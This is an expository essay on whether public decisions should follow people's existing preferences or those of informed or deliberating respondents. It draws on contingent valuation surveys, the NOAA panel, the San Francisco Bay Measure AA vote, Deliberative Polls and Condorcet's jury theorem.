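# Whose preferences should guide decisions: the public's as they stand, or those of informed respondents

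## The question and the kinds of respondents

Governments, health services and companies often base decisions on what people want, and they usually have to ask to find out. Elicitation is any procedure for getting people to state their preferences, such as a survey, a vote or a jury. The result is a stated preference, which is what a person says they would choose or pay, as distinct from what they actually choose. Whoever runs the procedure must decide whom to ask and how much those people should know before their answers count. Some writers think the public's preferences should count as they stand, while others would give more weight to people who have learned about the subject. This disagreement arises in environmental and health economics, opinion research, democratic theory and moral philosophy, and it now also concerns developers who train AI systems on people's ratings.

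The June 2016 vote on Measure AA, a tax to restore San Francisco Bay's marshes, illustrates the problem. According to Ballotpedia's *San Francisco Bay Restoration Authority “Clean and Healthy Bay” Parcel Tax*, property owners in the nine counties around the bay would pay $12 a year per parcel for twenty years, which officials expected to raise about $500 million. The tax needed two-thirds of all votes cast across the region and passed with about 70%. In four of the counties, however, support fell below two-thirds, ranging from 65% in Contra Costa to under 54% in Solano. If only those four had voted, the tax would have failed with 62%. Opponents complained that residents far from the bay would pay as much as those beside it. They also complained that the measure required no scientific advisory board to evaluate projects, in effect objecting to who would judge them.

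*Social Processes for Environmental Valuation* (1998), the final report of the European research project VALSE, describes how two differently prepared groups considered a plan to turn farmland in the fens of East Anglia back into wetland. Interviewers asked 713 people how much they would give, once, to a trust fund for the plan. This method, contingent valuation, uses surveys to estimate willingness to pay (the most money a person would give up to obtain a stated change) for goods that have no market. About a quarter could not name a figure and another 5% refused to. Separately, 16 local people met for four days to hear witnesses and discuss what priority wetland creation deserved. They backed a large nature reserve as well as small schemes led by farmers, and unanimously rejected doing nothing. A proposed recreation centre struck them as a theme park. They also suggested a wholesale market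 for local produce, an option that a survey asking only for a sum of money could not have revealed.

### Selection and preparation

Such differences come from two choices that people often confuse. The first is selection, or who answers: everyone, a random sample, or people chosen for what they know. The second is preparation, or what information, practice or discussion respondents get beforehand. An unprepared respondent answers with only the information and practice they already had. An informed respondent has the relevant facts, whether from a briefing or earlier study. A trained respondent has practised stating or trading off preferences before giving the answer that counts. Discussion exposes respondents to other people's arguments. A considered judgement is the preference a person states after receiving information and weighing arguments.

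Fishkin's *Strategies of Public Consultation* (2006) uses much the same distinction to classify consultations by "who" takes part and "what" kind of opinion they give. He combines four ways of choosing participants (self-selection, non-random sampling, random sampling, everyone) with two states of opinion, "raw" and "refined". Opinion counts as refined when people have considered a wide range of views, backed by sincere arguments and reasonably accurate information. Because Fishkin is writing about consulting the public, he has no category for experts. He also treats preparation as either present or absent, although an organiser can supply facts without discussion, or practice without either.

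His examples show that either of the two choices can go wrong without the other. When *Time* magazine invited votes for the person of the century, people in Turkey organised, and Atatürk came first in every category. Briefing those voters better would not have fixed the result, because the problem was who voted. When the political scientist George Bishop and his colleagues surveyed attitudes to the fictional "Public Affairs Act of 1975", large percentages of the public gave an opinion on it. A more accurate sample would only have measured those empty opinions more accurately.

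The common procedures differ in how they select respondents and how they prepare them. A referendum puts a question to everyone entitled to vote, and turnout determines who answers. A survey puts fixed questions to a sample of people, who each answer alone. A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people, typically 12 or 18 by Fishkin's account, who hear evidence and deliberate over several days. It is usually classed as a mini-public, which is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who learn about an issue and discuss it before giving a view. Jury organisers, however, often fill quotas instead of drawing lots. The Deliberative Poll, which Fishkin favours, gives a random sample a weekend of briefing and discussion. An expert panel consists of people chosen for their knowledge of the subject.

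| Procedure | Who answers | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Open website poll | Whoever volunteers | None |
| Referendum | Everyone entitled to vote, in practice those who turn out | None required, though voters may follow the campaign |
| Opinion survey | A random or quota sample | None |
| Contingent valuation survey | A random or quota sample | A short description of the good and the payment |
| Survey with practice rounds | A random or quota sample | Practice at the task itself |
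| Citizens' jury | A small group meant to resemble the population | Witnesses, questions, discussion |
| Deliberative Poll | A random sample | Briefing papers, discussion, questions to experts |
| Expert panel | People picked for knowledge | Earlier study and work |

These pairings are conventions, and other combinations are possible. An organiser could brief a whole electorate, though it would be very expensive. An ecologist who has never put a price on a marsh is informed but untrained.

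Most comparisons vary several choices at once, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the results. In the fens, the interviewers and the jury organisers asked different questions, and the VALSE researchers say that the survey addressed people as consumers and the jury as citizens. In *Economic and Participatory Approaches to Environmental Evaluation*, Kenyon and Hanley came closer to isolating one factor. They used a survey, a jury of 11 and a series of workshops to evaluate the same plan to restore floodplain forest in the Ettrick Valley, in the Scottish Borders.

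In the survey, researchers asked 336 people for a one-off donation. The average, excluding protest answers, was £13.18. Scaled up to the region's population, that came to £568,677 against a cost of £350,000, so the project passed a cost-benefit test. But the 95% confidence interval for the average ran from about £4 to £22, and the lower end scales up to roughly £179,000, which is well below the cost. The jurors, by contrast, gave advice on visitor access and long-term management. They listed wildlife, community spirit and farmers' approval as ways to judge such a project's success, but no economic measure.

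In the workshops, 44 people answered the survey's payment question, discussed the project's good and bad points in small groups, and then had the chance to revise their figure. Six raised it, and the average did not change by a statistically significant amount. Those who kept the same figure most often explained that their finances had not changed. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants also had no more information than the survey respondents, so the workshops tested the effect of discussion with hardly any new facts.

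New facts can matter more, and whether they raise or lower willingness to pay depends on which facts the researcher picks. Gibson and Burton (2009), in *Choice Experiments*, review studies that varied the information given to respondents, two of them about American wetlands. In Louisiana, Bergstrom, Stoll and Randall reminded one group of the benefits wetlands provide, and that group was willing to pay significantly more. In Kentucky, Whitehead and Blomquist told people about other natural areas that could serve as substitutes, and willingness to pay fell. Several other studies in the review found no effect, and Gibson and Burton call the evidence inconclusive. They do find that information tends to have more effect when the good is unfamiliar to respondents.

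### Beliefs and values

To see why information might change an answer, it helps to split a policy preference into two parts: what a person believes the policy will achieve, and how much they value those results. In simple form,

value to a person = sum over outcomes of (believed probability × value of the outcome) − cost.

Suppose a resident values clean water at $100. A restoration project would cost her $40, and she thinks it has a 30% chance of working. The expected benefit is 0.3 × $100 = $30, less than the cost, so she votes no. Then she learns that the chance is really 60%. She still values clean water at $100, but the expected benefit rises to $60, so she votes yes. If she then joins a discussion, hears about other uses for the money, and comes to value clean water at only $50, the expected benefit falls to 0.6 × $50 = $30 and she votes no again.

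She votes against the project both before and after the discussion, and in a survey she would offer $30 each time. But at first she doubts the project will work, and by the end she trusts it and cares less about the result. At her original valuation, she would support the project if its chance of success were above 40%; after the discussion, the chance would have to be above 80%. An official who saw only the votes might order more engineering studies, though her objection is no longer about engineering.

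On a real ballot, what voters value is harder to separate from what they expect a measure to achieve. *San Francisco Bay Protection Measure AA Passed with Voter Support*, a notice from the regional government ABAG, lists five purposes for the bay tax: less trash and pollution, better water quality, restored habitat, flood protection and more public access to the shore. A yes or no vote doesn't show which of these purposes a voter cares about or which they expect the tax to achieve.

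Gibson and Burton argue that economists routinely confuse people's preferences with their beliefs about how the world works. They imagine two students, Frank and Bella, who both care a great deal about forest biodiversity. A survey offers them policies with different amounts of native vegetation, plant species and protection for threatened species. Frank studies economics, knows nothing about forests and gives weight to all three. Bella studies ecology and knows that more vegetation will probably increase the other two, so she chooses on vegetation alone. An analyst would conclude from their choices that they have different preferences, though they differ only in what they know about forests.

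The same confusion can arise over a river where the government might cut nitrogen runoff, preserve the vegetation on the banks or remove non-native fish. Someone who does not know that the fish harm the river will put no value on removing them. An angler who does know may be torn, because removing them would make the river healthier but the fishing worse. In each case, the standard statistical model would give one number for the value of removing the fish and treat it as a matter of taste.

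Gibson and Burton's remedy is to ask about the two parts separately. Respondents would first score, from 0 to 100, how healthy the ecosystem would be after various changes, with no mention of cost. They would then choose between options at different prices, and the analyst would use each person's scores to work out what that person would pay for a healthier ecosystem. Gibson and Burton predict that most of the gap between experts and the public would appear in the scores, but they had not tested this when they wrote. They acknowledge that so many questions might overload respondents and that the scores would contain errors.

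If beliefs and values can be separated, analysts might take the beliefs from experts and the values from the public. Gibson and Burton point out that people who choose a policy because of a mistaken belief about a river will be disappointed with what they get, so they expect that analysts should use the experts' beliefs. The economist Michael Hanemann, whom they cite, observes that experts can determine a policy's physical effects and costs, but that this is different from saying what the result is worth. On this view, an analyst could combine the experts' 60% with the resident's own $100 and arrive at a yes without briefing her. But this doesn't settle whether to use her original $100 or the $50 she gave after the discussion, because a hydrologist can't say which figure is correct.

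In actual cases, corrected beliefs are seldom easy to separate from changed values. In a 2003 Deliberative Poll on American foreign policy, Fishkin reports, participants arrived wanting to reduce or end foreign aid, and only 18% knew that it made up 1% or less of the federal budget. By the end, 64% knew, and a majority wanted to increase aid. The shift seems to come from a corrected belief about how much the country was already spending. But the participants had also spent the weekend arguing with one another and questioning experts, which may have changed what they cared about.

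The formula is a simplification too. It leaves out dislike of risk, and it fits poorly with people who think in terms of duties. In the fens survey, respondents who regarded the rights of wildlife as inviolable offered significantly more than others, and they probably didn't reach their offers by multiplying a value by a probability. The formula also assumes that the resident had a value of $100 before anyone asked her, but she may have formed it while answering.

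### Prediction and design

Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999) start from that possibility in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*. They argue that people form many preferences while being questioned, so measuring preferences is closer to architecture than to archaeology. In their view, the profession therefore needs a "building code" for measuring preferences well, and the code must take into account whether the measurement is for prediction or design.

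When the goal is to predict what people will do, the best respondents are a representative sample who have not been briefed. Officials deciding whether to put a wetland tax on the ballot, for example, need to know how the electorate will vote, including the voters who have read nothing about it. A careful briefing would make the sample less like the electorate and the forecast less accurate. The resident who gives the project a 30% chance should be counted as a no, however wrong she is about the odds.

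Someone designing a policy wants to know which option would serve people best, so a respondent's mistake about the odds makes her answer worse evidence. This is the main reason to prefer informed respondents when designing policy. Kenyon and Hanley cite Payne and colleagues, and the philosopher Jon Elster, for the argument that decision makers should give more weight to someone who knows both sides of a question than to someone whose knowledge is limited.

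A partly informed sample may represent neither the public's actual opinion nor informed opinion. Fishkin raises this worry about standing internet panels, whose members answer surveys for years and start to pay more attention to public affairs because they expect questions.

The purposes also overlap. The Ettrick survey asked about a charitable donation, so its total could be read as a measure of the project's worth or as a forecast of what a fundraiser would collect. When the researchers showed workshop participants the total, some doubted that the money would come in, given the state of the local economy. Prediction also sometimes requires informed respondents. The bay tax expires in 2037, and a forecast of whether voters would renew it should allow for what they will have learned from living beside the restored marshes.

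There are four answers with serious defenders to whose preferences should guide a decision. The simplest is to use the preferences the public already has, as measured by a referendum or an ordinary survey. The second, Fishkin's, is to inform a representative sample of the public and count its considered judgements. The third is to rely on experts, or on people with direct experience of the matter. The fourth is to work out what people would want if they were informed, without briefing them, either by estimating it statistically from survey data or by reasoning about what someone with full information and a clear head would want.

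## The case for counting the public's preferences as they are

Supporters of using the public's existing preferences make three main arguments. First, people who pay for a decision and live with its results have an equal claim to be counted, however much they know about it. Second, a sample can represent a population only if it resembles that population, and in most populations few people are well informed about any given policy. Third, when many people answer, their mistakes may cancel out, so the combined answer is more accurate than most individual answers.

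### Sovereignty and equality

Economists generally treat people's own choices as the measure of what is good for them, a principle called consumer sovereignty. When a shopper buys tea instead of coffee, an economist infers that tea is worth more to her, without checking what she knows about either drink. In public policy, the principle requires officials to find out what citizens want and how much they want it, and to act on the total. An official who uses better-informed valuations instead replaces the citizens' choices with other people's.

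The political version of the argument adds a concern about power. Page and Shapiro (1988), in *Democracy, Information, and the Rational Public*, describe a theory of democracy in which citizens are the best judges of their own interests and the people who can most reliably make sure that someone pursues those interests. The second claim might hold even if citizens were poor judges. The philosopher James Mill argued in 1820 that one ruler, or a few, would take wealth from everyone else without limit unless the community could choose and check them. Knowing what people need doesn't remove this danger, because a ruler may still have no reason to provide it.

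Mill made exceptions. As Page and Shapiro note, he thought women could be left out because most or all of their interests were "involved" in those of their husbands or fathers, and he didn't rule out property qualifications. Anyone who would count only informed people has to assume, as Mill did about husbands, that the people who answer will answer well for those who don't. A briefed random sample is probably a much safer stand-in for the public than a husband was for his wife in 1820. But if the assumption is wrong, the people left out can't vote to correct it.

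Anyone who wants to count the public's preferences as they are still has to choose between counting votes and adding up willingness to pay, because consumer sovereignty and political equality can point to different procedures. Suppose two households care equally about a marsh, but one has an income of $20,000 and offers $10 while the other has $200,000 and offers $100. Adding up willingness to pay gives the richer household ten times the weight. A referendum weights them equally but ignores how strongly each person feels. James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock point out in *Simple Majority Voting* that, without some vote trading, people who are indifferent to an issue count as much as those most concerned about it.

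The legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the idea that democratic governments must take private preferences as given. Ferejohn (1993), in *Must Preferences Be Respected in a Democracy?*, summarises three kinds of case in which Sunstein would override what people choose as consumers. In the first, citizens have reached a different collective judgement, for example about social justice. In the second, people have adapted to unjust conditions and stopped wanting what they think they can't have. In the third, people make choices, such as addictive ones, that harm them over their lifetime.

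Ferejohn considers two reasons for the state not to change people's preferences. The first is that people have complete preferences before society or the state affects them, so the state has no business changing them. The second, which he calls Burkean, is that society does shape preferences, but politicians can rarely predict the effects of intervening and can't be trusted to choose well. Ferejohn replies that the Burkean view gives little reason to favour whatever shapes preferences when the government doesn't. If advertisers have already influenced what people want, leaving those wants alone protects the advertisers' influence. This weakens the claim that existing preferences are a neutral starting point, though it doesn't show that officials would do better.

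Mistaken beliefs pose a different problem. Counting the vote of the resident who underestimated the restoration project's chances respects her choice but works against what she wanted to achieve. A defender can answer that whoever writes the briefing that corrects her gains influence over the result. Page and Shapiro raise the same worry about the experts who appear in the news, asking who funds and trains them and who decides which ones deserve to be heard.

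Page and Shapiro also discuss a theory of democracy that requires voters to know much less. Voters need only remove governments when times are bad and re-elect them when times are good. Politicians who want to stay in office then have a reason to find policies that will please people once they have experienced the results. The theory suits offices that come up for election every few years. It is less useful for a single irreversible decision, such as whether to drain a marsh, because punishing whoever drained it won't restore the marsh.

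### The survey as a substitute for a referendum

People show what tea is worth to them by buying it, but nobody can buy a personal quantity of clean air. In *The Interpretation of Voting in the Allocation of Economic Resources* (1943), the American economist Howard Bowen distinguished individual goods from "social goods", such as a beautified landscape, which everyone receives in the same amount. He valued one more unit of a social good by adding together what each person would give up for it. If three neighbours would pay $30, $10 and $5 for a row of trees, the trees are worth $45 to them and should be planted if they cost $36.

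Since the neighbours can't reveal these amounts by shopping, Bowen suggested voting as "the closest substitute for consumer choice" (quoted in Carson and Hanemann, *Contingent Valuation*, 2005). He argued that a poll of a representative sample would mean the same thing as a vote by all citizens, if pollsters asked the question in the same way. According to Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, he even thought a scientifically selected sample might be more accurate than a general vote, unless every person was sure to vote. Random sampling avoids the self-selection that occurs when only some people vote.

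But a vote can give a different answer from Bowen's sum. If the three neighbours split the $36 equally, each pays $12, and only the one who values the trees at $30 votes yes. The trees lose by two votes to one, although they are worth more than they cost. The vote depends on the median willingness to pay, here $10, which is the highest price at least half the voters would accept. The cost-benefit test depends on the average, here $15. Carson and Hanemann say a contingent valuation survey can supply either figure, but that the method doesn't determine which one officials should use.

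Whichever figure analysts use, the sample has to resemble the population in whatever affects people's answers. Suppose 30% of a region's residents visit a marsh and would each pay $50 to restore it, while the other 70% never go and would each pay $10. The true average is 0.3 × $50 + 0.7 × $10 = $22. If visitors are more willing to take part and make up half the sample, the sample average is $30, more than a third too high. Visitors are also likely to know more about the marsh, so a researcher who selects well-informed people will often select people with different interests as well. How well analysts can extend such a sample's answers to everyone else depends on how well they can separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of those interests.

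In 1954 the economist Paul Samuelson challenged Bowen's proposal, arguing that people have a selfish reason to misstate how much they value public goods. If officials charge people according to what they say a park is worth to them, each person gains by claiming not to care and letting others pay. Samuelson applied this argument specifically to questionnaires, and Carson and Hanemann describe his paper as a major obstacle to using surveys in this way.

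The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 brought the question into the courts and government agencies. Much of the damage from such a spill falls on people who will never visit the coast but are glad that it exists. Economists call this benefit passive-use value, and it doesn't show up in what people buy or where they travel. For the state of Alaska, Carson and colleagues surveyed Americans and estimated that the public would pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. Another estimate put the direct loss from cancelled recreation in Prince William Sound at only $4 million. When researchers sponsored by Exxon concluded that this survey method, contingent valuation, was unreliable, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US agency writing the rules on damages, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess it.

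Arrow, Solow and colleagues' *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation* (1993) adopted Bowen's idea almost directly. The panel recommended treating the survey as "a self-contained referendum" in which respondents vote on whether to tax themselves for a stated purpose. An interviewer would name a price and ask for a yes or no. The panel preferred this to asking people for the most they would pay, because people rarely have to put a price on a public good and because they can name a large sum to make a point without having to pay it. With a fixed price, respondents have no strategic reason to misstate whether they would pay.

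The panel did not want respondents to answer with only the knowledge they arrived with. Before voting, they were to learn:

- what the proposed programme would do, described accurately;
- how often oil spills happen, how much damage they do overall, how much is already being spent on them, and what was unusual about this one;
- what similar natural resources remained undamaged, with a forceful reminder just before the vote;
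- how they would pay, and that paying would leave them less to spend on other things, including other environmental programmes.

The panel wanted technical experts to estimate how quickly a damaged coast would recover and to convert future losses into present values. Respondents would say only what it was worth to avoid a given state of damage for a set period, such as a year. This resembles Gibson and Burton's proposal to take beliefs from experts and values from the public.

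Arrow and colleagues wanted respondents to know at least as much as the average voter in a real referendum on a public good. They expected a cautious study to go further, since reminders of other spills and other uses for money tend to restrain exaggerated offers. But they also saw a danger in requiring too much knowledge. Even very good surveys, they said, rarely get less than 20% non-response, and the least educated people are especially likely to be missing. If researchers then throw out protest answers and implausibly high figures, the remaining respondents may be "interested and specially instructed quasi-experts". The panel therefore called for a "high but not forbidding" standard of information and for probability sampling, in which chance determines who is selected.

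The referendum model is therefore a compromise. It selects respondents as the measurement argument requires, but by the time they vote they know more than the public they represent, which makes them less useful for forecasting. Arrow and colleagues nonetheless wanted researchers to compare such surveys with actual ballots to check the method. Researchers who made such a comparison for Washington State's vote on a carbon tax found substantial limits to predicting voters' behaviour from surveys, according to ProMarket.

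Later economists kept the central idea. Carson argues that a yes-or-no survey question gives people the same incentives as a binding ballot if they believe the government may act on the results and could make them pay. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) still treats the advisory referendum format as fundamental. It gives less weight to the panel's preference for personal interviews, which predates internet surveys and which researchers never widely adopted.

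### Do mistakes cancel out?

Counting uninformed answers would do little harm if they were random. Take 1,000 voters choosing between two options, one of which is better. Suppose 100 of them are informed and split 80 to 20 for the better option, while the other 900 vote as if tossing a coin. On average the 900 contribute 450 votes to each side, so the expected result is

80 + 450 = 530 for the better option, and 20 + 450 = 470 against.

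The uninformed votes roughly cancel out, so the informed tenth of voters usually decides the result. The better option wins about 97% of the time.

Now suppose the 900 lean slightly toward the worse option, and only 45% of them choose the better one. It gets 405 votes from them and 80 from the informed voters, for a total of 485, and loses by 30. The better option needs about 46.7% of the 900 to tie, so the informed minority can overcome a small shared error but not one of five percentage points. With 1,000 voters, the better option would still win by chance about 15% of the time, but with a million voters in the same proportions it almost never would.

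In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a more general result, now called his jury theorem. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group chooses between two options by majority vote, and one of them is correct. Each member has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is greater than one half, and whether one member is right is statistically independent of whether the others are. Then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches 1 as the group grows. For a group of odd size n, that probability is

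P(majority right) = sum over k from (n + 1)/2 to n of [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] × pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

Each term is the chance that exactly k members are right.

| Group | Chance that each member is right | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,001 voters | 52% | about 90% |
| 13 jurors | 70% | about 94% |
| 10,001 voters | 52% | over 99.9% |

The 13 jurors do slightly better than 1,001 voters who are barely better than chance, but about 1,500 such voters would match them. On these assumptions, a national electorate would beat any small panel that was less than perfect. But if each voter were right only 48% of the time, by the same formula a majority of 1,001 would be right about 10% of the time, and a larger group would do even worse.

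The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a levee will hold for fifty years. Whether clean water should be worth $100 or $50 to a resident may not be such a question. If it isn't, a large majority for one figure is no evidence that the figure is right, and the argument for counting everyone has to rest on equality or representativeness.

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because voters have often read the same reports and learned the same ways of thinking. Suppose that the available evidence is sound 80% of the time, and each voter is then right with probability 0.6. The other 20% of the time it is misleading, and each voter is right with probability only 0.2. A voter's average chance of being right is still 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. But a majority of 10,001 voters is now right only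 about 80% of the time, and adding voters can't raise that figure above 80%, because the majority is almost always right when the evidence is sound and almost always wrong when it is misleading.

For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the assumption of independence "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem, in which large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. In the example, 13 people drawn from the same voters would be right about 62% of the time, compared with 80% for the crowd. The crowd has this advantage only over smaller groups whose members are equally competent. Thirteen jurors who were each right 70% of the time, independently, would beat the crowd however large it was, although real jurors hear the same witnesses and so share errors too.

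Page and Shapiro offer evidence that public opinion is more sensible than individual ignorance would suggest. In American surveys from 1935 to the late 1980s, they found 1,128 policy questions that pollsters had asked more than once. On 58% of them, collective opinion changed by less than six percentage points, roughly the smallest change that they could confidently distinguish from sampling error. Of the significant changes, 44% were under ten points. Opinion swung back and forth on only 31 of the 173 questions asked often enough to detect such swings.

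Stability alone proves little, since 900 people tossing coins would also produce a stable total. Page and Shapiro answer that totals differ widely from question to question and fit together in ways that reflect recognisable values. Lopsided majorities also support their argument. If 90% of respondents were guessing at random between two options, the winning side's expected share would be at most 55%, even if everyone else agreed. A 70% majority implies that at least 40% of respondents were not guessing, though they could have shared a mistake.

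Page and Shapiro also report that opinion usually changes for understandable reasons. For example, fewer people want to spend money on the space programme in a recession, and support for a military response rises after reports of an attack on American forces. They admit that this part of their case is harder to quantify and more open to dispute. They call opinion sensible when it responds as a reasonable citizen would to the information in the American media, and they acknowledge that this information can be false or biased, as in the deceptions surrounding the Gulf of Tonkin and the Vietnam War. They also found that statements by experts and commentators in the news were associated with very large changes in opinion. If people respond reasonably to the same misleading report, they will make the same mistake together, as in the example with misleading evidence.

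Valuation surveys provide evidence of another kind of shared error. Arrow and colleagues describe a study in which different groups said what they would pay to keep migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. The average was as high for saving 2,000 birds as for saving 20,000 or 200,000. The researchers had told respondents that 2,000 birds was much less than 1% of the population and 200,000 about 2%, so people may reasonably have seen little difference. If that does not explain the result, the answers suggest that people were expressing general approval of saving birds, and a larger sample would not correct this error. In another survey, people overstated how many strawberries they would buy, sometimes by as much as 50%. Arrow and colleagues noted that this survey was fairly casual, but they expected some overstatement in contingent valuation generally.

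How far the cancelling argument applies therefore has to be tested issue by issue. Political scientists can look for a shared lean by using regression to estimate how uninformed people would answer if they knew more. If the estimate is close to the actual result, counting uninformed answers has probably distorted the result little.

### When a vote beats a survey

Osborne and Turner (2010), in *Cost Benefit Analyses versus Referenda*, show that a vote and a survey of the same public can lead to different decisions because people may behave differently in them. They compare a referendum with a survey that adds up everyone's willingness to pay, and ask which is more likely to choose the policy with the greatest total benefit. The answer depends on whether people disagree because their preferences differ or because their information does.

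In a private-value decision, people understand the options and want different things. Choosing where to put a landfill is an example, since everyone wants it near someone else. If people answer honestly, the survey always picks the policy with the larger total benefit. A referendum can fail to do this, as it did with the three neighbours' trees, where two weak objections outvoted one strong preference.

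In a common-value decision, everyone wants the same result but some people don't know which policy will produce it. Suppose a neighbourhood of 100 people must choose between two park designs, A and B. All of them want a good place for skating and ball games, and each gains one unit of benefit if the better design is chosen. Twenty have studied the drawings and know that A is better. The other 80 think there is a 70% chance that B is better. A survey asks each person for the difference in value between the designs. Each informed person reports 1 in favour of A, and each uninformed person reports 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 in favour of B. The totals are 20 for A and 80 × 0.4 = 32 for B, so adding up the answers leads to the worse design.

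In general, let a be the probability that uninformed people give to the option that is actually better, and suppose a is below one half. The survey then goes wrong when

number informed < (1 − 2a) × number uninformed.

In the park example, 20 is less than (1 − 0.6) × 80 = 32.

If all 80 uninformed residents followed their hunch in a referendum, B would win by 80 votes to 20. Osborne and Turner predict that they will abstain instead, for a reason that the political scientists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer called the swing voter's curse. Suppose there are only two voters, one informed and one uninformed, who want the same thing. The informed one votes for the better design. The uninformed one changes nothing if she votes the same way, but if she votes the other way she creates a tie, and a coin toss may select the worse design. Her vote can only do harm, so she does better to abstain.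 In the neighbourhood, the 80 would abstain and A would win by 20 votes to none.

If some residents will support one design whatever the facts, the uninformed have a reason to vote after all. With 15 residents committed to B and 5 to A, the uninformed would cast ten more votes for A than for B, which would cancel B's lead and leave the choice to the informed. To do this, they must know roughly how many committed voters each side has, which is a lot to expect.

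An official might prefer to ask the 20 people who know, and the economist Jerry Hausman would rather rely on experts than on valuation surveys. Osborne and Turner object that committed supporters of one design would pretend to be impartial and informed, so the official couldn't tell whom to trust. In a referendum, nobody has to identify the informed because the uninformed abstain. The model is an unusual defence of leaving the decision to the public, since it works only if most of the public defers to people who know more.

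It also makes abstention crucial. If uninformed people voted on their hunches, a referendum would do worse than a survey even in a common-value decision, because the survey at least records that they are unsure. With 40 informed and 60 uninformed residents, an honest survey gives 40 for A against 60 × 0.4 = 24 for B and gets the right answer, while a vote on hunches chooses B by 60 to 40.

There is fairly good evidence that uninformed people abstain, but less evidence about why. Osborne and Turner cite a study by David Dreyer Lassen of a referendum in Copenhagen on decentralising city services. The city had already tried the change in arbitrarily chosen pilot districts, so residents there knew more about it. By one estimate, being informed made people 20 percentage points more likely to vote. Residents of other districts who didn't vote may have been deferring to better-informed neighbours,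 or may just have been less interested in a change they hadn't experienced. Osborne and Turner knew of no laboratory experiment in which uninformed people had abstained strategically, although people had voted strategically in other ways in some experiments.

Osborne and Turner's case for a difference between the two procedures also depends on people answering surveys honestly while voting strategically. If people treated a survey as strategically as a vote, those with private values would report the largest or smallest amount allowed, and the survey would provide no more information than a ballot. In a common-value decision, uninformed respondents would give answers close to zero and leave the matter to the informed. Surveys and referendums would then lead to the same decisions. Osborne and Turner doubt that this happens, because actual survey answers don't cluster at the extremes and people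 take a referendum more seriously. Their view is in tension with Carson's claim that a well-designed survey gives people the same incentives as a ballot. The panel's format, with a fixed price and a no-answer option, is closer to a ballot than the survey in the model is, so the procedures may differ less than the model implies.

Officials must also know which kind of decision they face. Osborne and Turner think common values matter for many environmental policies, because people find it hard to value cleaner drinking water before they have lived with it, or a clean beach when they have known only a dirty one. They suggest checking whether valuations change systematically as people learn more. In one study they cite, researchers asked people to value a scheme to compensate farmers for damage by wild geese, then gave them a week to think and talk it over. About a third changed their valuations,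 mostly downwards. But, as in the foreign-aid poll, discussion may have changed their values too, so the revisions don't show that everyone wanted the same thing all along.

Most real decisions involve both shared and conflicting goals. Everyone around a marsh may want flood protection and be unsure whether restoration will provide it, while farmers and birdwatchers want different things from the land. If uninformed residents don't vote, the result may be more accurate about the floods but less representative of what residents want from the land, because nonvoters may have different interests from voters. Osborne and Turner suggest that allowing uninformed people to skip a survey could improve its results, whereas Arrow and colleagues treat high non-response as grounds for calling a survey unreliable. Whether non-response helps or harms the results depends on whether the people who don't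 answer lack only information or also want something different.

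## The case for informing a representative sample

Some organisers choose a group of citizens by lot and brief all of them on the issue before asking for their answers. They hope to keep the fairness of a referendum while correcting factual mistakes. No official has to decide which citizens are informed or impartial, because the group is chosen at random. A resident who underestimates a restoration project's chance of success can learn the real odds from the briefing.

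Random selection is arguably fair because every adult has the same chance of taking part, whatever their education or income. If organisers pick 400 people from 4 million adults, that chance is 1 in 10,000. An equal chance of taking part is weaker than a vote for everyone, since almost all adults end up with no say. But participants have more reason than most voters to learn about the issue, because one person among 400 might affect the result, while one voter among millions hardly ever does. Fishkin has found that people who think their voice matters study the material and ask hard questions, and that about 70% change their minds in the process.

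Overall opinion may change much less than individual opinions do. In a group of 100 that starts evenly split, 35 supporters could become opponents while 35 opponents become supporters. Seventy people would have changed their minds, but the group would still be evenly split.

Defenders also value the discussion itself. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, draw on a tradition in democratic theory, associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in which collective decisions become legitimate when free and equal citizens justify their views to one another. Adding up private preferences involves no such exchange, even if every respondent is well informed. On this view, sending every household a good leaflet would not be enough, because discussion is part of what makes the answers worth acting on.

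### How a Deliberative Poll works

Fishkin first described the Deliberative Poll in 1988. It normally has six parts, although not every poll includes the last:

1. **First poll.** Organisers ask a random sample for their opinions before telling them anything. They then invite the sample to an event, and can later compare those who came with those who didn't.
2. **Briefing.** Participants receive written material that sets out the competing arguments. Organisers also publish it, so that outsiders can check it.
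3. **Small groups.** Organisers assign participants to groups at random. A trained moderator keeps the discussion civil and makes sure that the main arguments for and against each option come up.
4. **Questions to experts.** Each group prepares questions, which participants put to experts and politicians who disagree with one another.
5. **Second poll.** Participants answer the original questions again, in a private questionnaire. Nobody asks them to agree.
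6. **Control group.** A separate sample answers both polls without attending the event.

The control group matters because opinion can change for reasons unrelated to the event, such as a flood in the same month. Suppose support for a levee rises from 40% to 58% among participants and from 40% to 46% in the control group. The event then accounts for about 12 of the 18 points. Separating the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion requires a different kind of experiment.

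Deliberative Polls need larger groups than most other deliberative events because they estimate percentages. For a simple random sample and an evenly divided question, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 people and 4 points with 500. With 16 people it is about 25 points, so a change from 50% to 70% could easily be due to chance. A group that small can still produce good reasons or a workable plan.

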